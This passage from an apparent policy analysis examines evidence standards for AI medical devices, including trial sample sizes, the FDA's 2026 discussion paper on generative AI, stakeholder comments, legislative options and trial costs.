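- **Phase 1, around the time of clearance:** the maker runs a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work, with safety and usability goals set in advance.
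- **Phase 2, after clearance:** the maker runs an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers, with planned analyses of subgroups.

Special controls already require performance tests for most radiology software that detects or diagnoses disease, and makers usually run these tests on archived scans. The team is therefore wrong, for this software, to justify Phase 0 by "the absence of any pre-clearance evidence standard". Phase 0 would still help by covering general image-processing software, whose special controls specify no performance test, and by making companies disclose whose data they used, which few FDA summaries do now.

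In Phase 1, a maker could learn whether staff open the alerts and act on them, but 500 patients would be too few to test accuracy well. Of 500 consecutive patients given head CT scans, about 25 would have bleeding. If the program that looks for bleeding found 23 of those bleeds, its sensitivity would be 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 98%. The earlier example of a test on archived scans, with 150 bleeds, gave a much narrower interval. The study could also miss rare harms, because even if the software harmed none of the 500 patients, the true rate of harm could be as high as about six in 1,000.

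Lunde and co-authors defend the figure of 500 patients by pointing out that most of the 34 registered trials were smaller, but that doesn't show that 500 is enough. It is also unclear whether a maker could start selling a device before finishing Phase 1. In their conclusion, the researchers ask the FDA to require registered prospective trials before clearance for all Class II and Class III AI devices. Taken literally, that would include software that only sharpens images.

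### What a trial of 2,000 patients could detect

Phase 2 is the only part of the plan designed to measure patients' health, but 2,000 patients would often be too few. Investigators normally work out a trial's size from the effect they want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and they want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. The second figure is the trial's power. With two groups of equal size, the number of patients needed is approximately:

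patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of patients who die without the software, p₂ is the share who die with it, and 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% figures. If the software cuts deaths from 2.0% to 1.6%, the term in square brackets is 0.0353 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so the trial needs about 17,300 patients in each group.

| Deaths without the software | Deaths with it | Relative reduction | Patients needed per group |
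|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.6% | 20% | 17,300 |
| 2.0% | 0.6% | 70% | 1,000 |
| 10.0% | 8.0% | 20% | 3,200 |
| 10.0% | 6.6% | 34% | 1,000 |

A trial with 1,000 patients in each of two groups could detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to about 6.6%, which would be a remarkable result for diagnostic software. It would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%. The Taiwanese trial of ECG warnings enrolled 15,965 patients and only narrowly established that the death rate fell, from 4.3% to 3.6%. With 2,000 patients, it would have had about a one in eight chance of detecting that difference. Hospitals might also read an inconclusive result from such a small trial as proof that useful software doesn't work.

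The problem is worse for subgroups. If one in ten participants belonged to a particular ethnic group, the trial would have about 100 of them in each arm. Among those patients, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in deaths from 10% to roughly 1%.

Many trials would also have to assign whole hospitals to use the software or not, because a doctor can't easily ignore alerts for every second patient. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information. With 20 hospitals, 100 patients at each and a correlation of just 0.01 between the results of patients at the same hospital, 2,000 patients would be about as informative as 1,000 assigned individually.

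For other devices, 2,000 patients would be more than enough. A maker of stroke software, for example, needs to show only that treatment starts sooner. If the time to treatment has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a trial with about 210 patients in each group could detect an 11-minute improvement.

Under a better rule, the FDA would set the outcome and the smallest worthwhile effect for each type of device, then calculate the trial's size from them. The choice of outcome matters as much as the trial's size. Lunde and co-authors list length of stay as a Phase 2 outcome, but classed it as a process measure when counting existing trials.

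If the rule covered every device, the trials would also need a very large number of patients. Almarie and colleagues counted 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. If each had needed a trial of 2,000 patients, their makers would have had to enroll 336,000 people, about three times as many as in MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial. Many would have been in trials of image-processing software that couldn't plausibly affect survival.

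### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

The FDA is considering a different approach for devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and it doesn't propose any change in policy or set out what evidence the agency expects in future submissions. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency's 2019 paper on changes to AI software took years to lead to guidance.

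The agency suggests judging the risk of a software function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence rises in four steps: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, information that does, actions under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies even when a device only provides information. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain carries a lot. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The FDA also counts both too much and too little caution as errors, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would do badly.

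Before sale, makers would test the finished product in two stages, benchmarking and then clinical confirmation. The FDA compares this approach with the way doctors qualify. In benchmarking, makers would run the product through large sets of test cases. These might check whether the software recognizes emergencies, calculates doses correctly, understands different dialects and stays within its purpose when a user tries to trick it.

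Suppose the CT program's maker also builds a chatbot that asks people who have hit their heads about their symptoms and tells them whether to seek emergency care. The FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigor:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the maker runs the chatbot on stored messages from real patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the chatbot works on live cases, but patients and staff don't see its answers.
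3. **Standardized patients:** trained actors describe head injuries to it.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians grade its answers to real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** the maker follows patients who use it, perhaps assigning them at random.

Only a prospective study could show whether people with head injuries do better with the chatbot, and only if the maker recorded what happened to them. The FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

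When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". That standard would be sensible if the patient would otherwise have seen such a clinician, but it still tests the quality of the advice rather than its effect on health.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and checking whether performance gets worse.

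Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A premarket study tests one version of the software on one set of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory help to makers of AI medical devices, but its argument is sound for accuracy, especially when the software changes often.

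Monitoring is much weaker as a way to learn whether patients benefit. If the CT program's maker monitored it perfectly, the company would know every month whether the program still found 90% of bleeds. It wouldn't know whether fewer patients ended up disabled, because it would have no comparison group of similar patients treated without the program. Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring would therefore add no outcome evidence afterward, unless the FDA also required such a group.

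The FDA may not make the trade anyway. It has suggested, in guidance on De Novo requests and premarket approval, that data collected after sale could settle remaining questions about effectiveness. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on that idea.

A pilot called TEMPO already goes further than the discussion paper. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorization requirements. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Researchers can't tell from the pilot's data whether the agent helps unless they can compare its users with people who didn't have it, because many patients with depression or anxiety improve over time without treatment.

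Sources disagree about how many authorized devices the discussion paper concerns. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device, but Innolitics describes UpDoc's software, cleared in December 2025, as having a function based on a large language model. Both descriptions may be defensible, since Innolitics also says the software's conversation runs on top of a fixed protocol.

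### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Business groups accept that riskier software needs more evidence, but they worry about how the FDA would apply its grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to a much heavier burden, so companies would design around the grid's boundaries instead of the actual risks. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general assessment of "competency". Task-specific tests make sense because software that gives excellent advice on head injuries may be terrible at advising on insulin.

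The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default. The FDA is concerned that patients can't check an answer the way a clinician could. The risk depends largely on how urgent the decision is, because a patient who gets a doubtful answer about a routine visit next month has time to ask a doctor, but someone with a head injury may not.

AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, objected more strongly to new requirements when it responded to an earlier FDA request for comments about monitoring. It warned that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could undermine both safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed prefers to rely on the quality rules that device makers already follow.

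*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that clinicians' groups want developers to carry the responsibility and consider them best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is reasonable for accuracy, since the developer controls the software and can see results from many sites. Responsibility for outcomes is harder to assign to one party, because the hospital holds the records of deaths and readmissions and decides how staff use the alerts. A rule that made developers responsible for outcome trials would therefore work only if hospitals shared their records. Lunde and co-authors want liability law to discourage the use of poorly validated tools, so they would leave more of the risk with clinicians and hospitals.

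Patient advocates are more concerned about products that the FDA doesn't review at all. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring and said current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience that is "not always happening".

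None of the proposals so far would apply to a chatbot that falls outside the legal definition of a device, however strict the evidence rules become. Covington notes that the FDA didn't settle which generative AI functions meet that definition.

None of these groups argues mainly for outcome trials. The National Center for Health Research made the clearest demand for them during the dispute over Harrison.ai's petition, which the FDA denied in April 2026.

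### What the FDA can do without Congress

The FDA could require outcome evidence under existing law by writing a study into special controls. It could probably do this for only one type of device at a time, and only if it concluded that the study was necessary. For sepsis scores, it could ask for a comparison of hospitals with and without the software.

Makers of existing products would have reason to oppose such a change. They could argue that the FDA accepted less evidence from them before, and that nothing has happened since to make an outcome trial necessary. The agency could more easily justify requiring an outcome trial for a new type of device.

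A few broader changes would probably need an act of Congress:

- **A trial for every AI device.** A single requirement covering all AI devices, whatever their risk, would conflict with the rule that the FDA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to judge equivalence.
- **Clearance that expires.** A 510(k) clearance has no end date. Congress could let the FDA grant temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker finishes a trial, much as accelerated approval obliges drug companies to confirm a benefit.
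- **Registration of accuracy studies.** Lunde and co-authors want investigators to register every evaluation of AI that affects patients, but the statute covers only certain controlled trials. Journals and research funders could insist on registration without waiting for Congress.

The FDA has not said whether current law would let it carry out the ideas in its discussion paper. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may require new powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can do the work of doctors, who are licensed by states rather than the FDA.

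Two proposals would add new provisions to federal law. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan. The University of California's health system, which runs six academic health centers, makes a related proposal in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). It asks the government for "sandboxes", a term that usually means supervised settings with relaxed rules.

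Academic centers would be good places to run outcome trials because they have researchers, ethics boards and patients' records, and can switch software on for some wards before others. Congress could get outcome evidence fairly cheaply by making lighter regulation conditional on such trials, but only relaxing the rules might bring more software with no more evidence. The plan is aimed at software the centers build themselves, not at the commercial products on the FDA's list, and results from a teaching hospital may not hold in a small rural one.

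The other proposal is a licensing system. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. They consider licensing most important for AI that sets its own goals and acts without supervision. A license could include a period of supervised practice, but supervisors would learn more about the software's mistakes than about its effect on survival.

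### The 2027 user-fee law

Congress will have an opportunity to change device law in September 2027, when the FDA's authority to charge companies fees for device reviews expires. Lawmakers can't easily let it lapse, because the fees pay for many of the reviewers. They have used earlier bills renewing the fees to change other parts of device law. The 2012 user-fee act, for example, let makers request De Novo classification without first having a 510(k) refused.

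The fee agreement is unlikely to produce outcome evidence. The FDA negotiates it with industry and, in return for the fees, commits to goals that mostly concern the speed of review, such as 90 days for a 510(k). Any requirement for trials would probably have to come from lawmakers, who could use the fee bill to make clearances expire or to give the FDA extra money to oversee studies of devices already on sale. They could also use the bill to weaken evidence requirements.

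At least one bill in the present Congress would give AI a larger role in care without setting a new evidence standard. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes Representative David Schweikert's proposal to let AI prescribe drugs where a state permits it and the FDA has authorized the product. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025, and any later progress is unconfirmed. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

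### When slower access harms patients

The best argument against stricter rules is that patients can die waiting for software that works. Suppose a program prevents seven deaths per 1,000 patients, the difference found in the Taiwanese ECG trial, and hospitals would use it for 50,000 patients a year. Delaying it by two years would result in about 700 preventable deaths.

Some makers have also dropped promising tools because FDA authorization is expensive and complex, according to Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026). Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers of decision support software remove time-sensitive alerts so that the software won't count as a device, which leaves clinicians with less useful tools. Stricter evidence rules would give developers more reason to avoid review this way.

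These losses occur only with software that helps, and without a trial nobody knows which software that is. The older mammography programs show the harm that can follow from approving software that doesn't help. The study by Fenton and colleagues came nine years after ImageChecker's approval, and at the rate they found, every million mammograms read with such software would have produced 30,000 extra false alarms.

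A trial after clearance avoids much of this dilemma if hospitals adopt the software in random order, because the first hospitals can start using it at once. The Houston stroke trial used a similar design. The FDA would have to plan such a trial before the software spread.

### Who could afford the trials?

At an illustrative $1,000 a patient, a 2,000-patient trial would cost $2 million, and one large enough to detect a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.6% would cost about $35 million. A large scanner company could easily pay $2 million, but a start-up might have to raise it from investors before selling anything. If researchers took outcomes from existing records at $100 a patient, the same trials would cost $200,000 and about $3.5 million.

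Collecting evidence after a device goes on sale lets a small firm pay for the work from revenue, but it doesn't remove the burden. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that regulation throughout a product's life raises barriers to entry and helps concentrate the market. A company with one product has to build much the same monitoring system as a company with 30. Paragon Health Institute proposes to limit the burden by focusing surveillance where it matters most and using shared data networks.

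The table compares the main options, at $1,000 a patient where a cost is given.

| Change | Evidence about patients' health | Delay before sale | Cost and effect on small firms | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests with demographic reporting (Phase 0) | None | Short, since many makers already run such tests | Low | No, if the FDA acts by device type |
| Prospective study of 500 patients (Phase 1) | Little | Months or more, if required before sale | About $500,000, hard to pay before revenue | Probably, if it covers all AI devices |
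| Trial of 2,000 patients for every device (Phase 2) | Some, but small benefits would be missed | None | About $2 million per device, a heavy burden for small firms | Probably |
| Trials only where accuracy isn't enough, sized by device type | The most | None, if hospitals adopt in random order | From about $400,000 to $35 million, hard for small firms unless makers share | No for one device type, probably for a general rule |
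| Less testing before sale and more monitoring | None without a comparison group | Shorter than now | Easier to enter the market, but costly to stay | Possibly |
| Separate rules for academic centers | Depends on the studies Congress requires | Unclear | Little direct effect on companies | Yes |

Requiring outcome trials only for devices whose accuracy is a poor guide to their benefit, such as sepsis scores, would produce the most useful evidence for the money. Image-processing software would be exempt, and stroke programs would need only a smaller study of treatment times. But the remaining trials would include some of the largest, so a small firm with a single risk score might be unable to pay for one.

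Companies with similar products could share one trial. If ten makers split the $35 million cost equally, each would pay $3.5 million, and none could benefit from the result without contributing. The products would have to be similar enough to pool their results. Two sepsis scores that flag different patients might need separate trials, and the FDA would have to decide whether they did before anyone enrolled.
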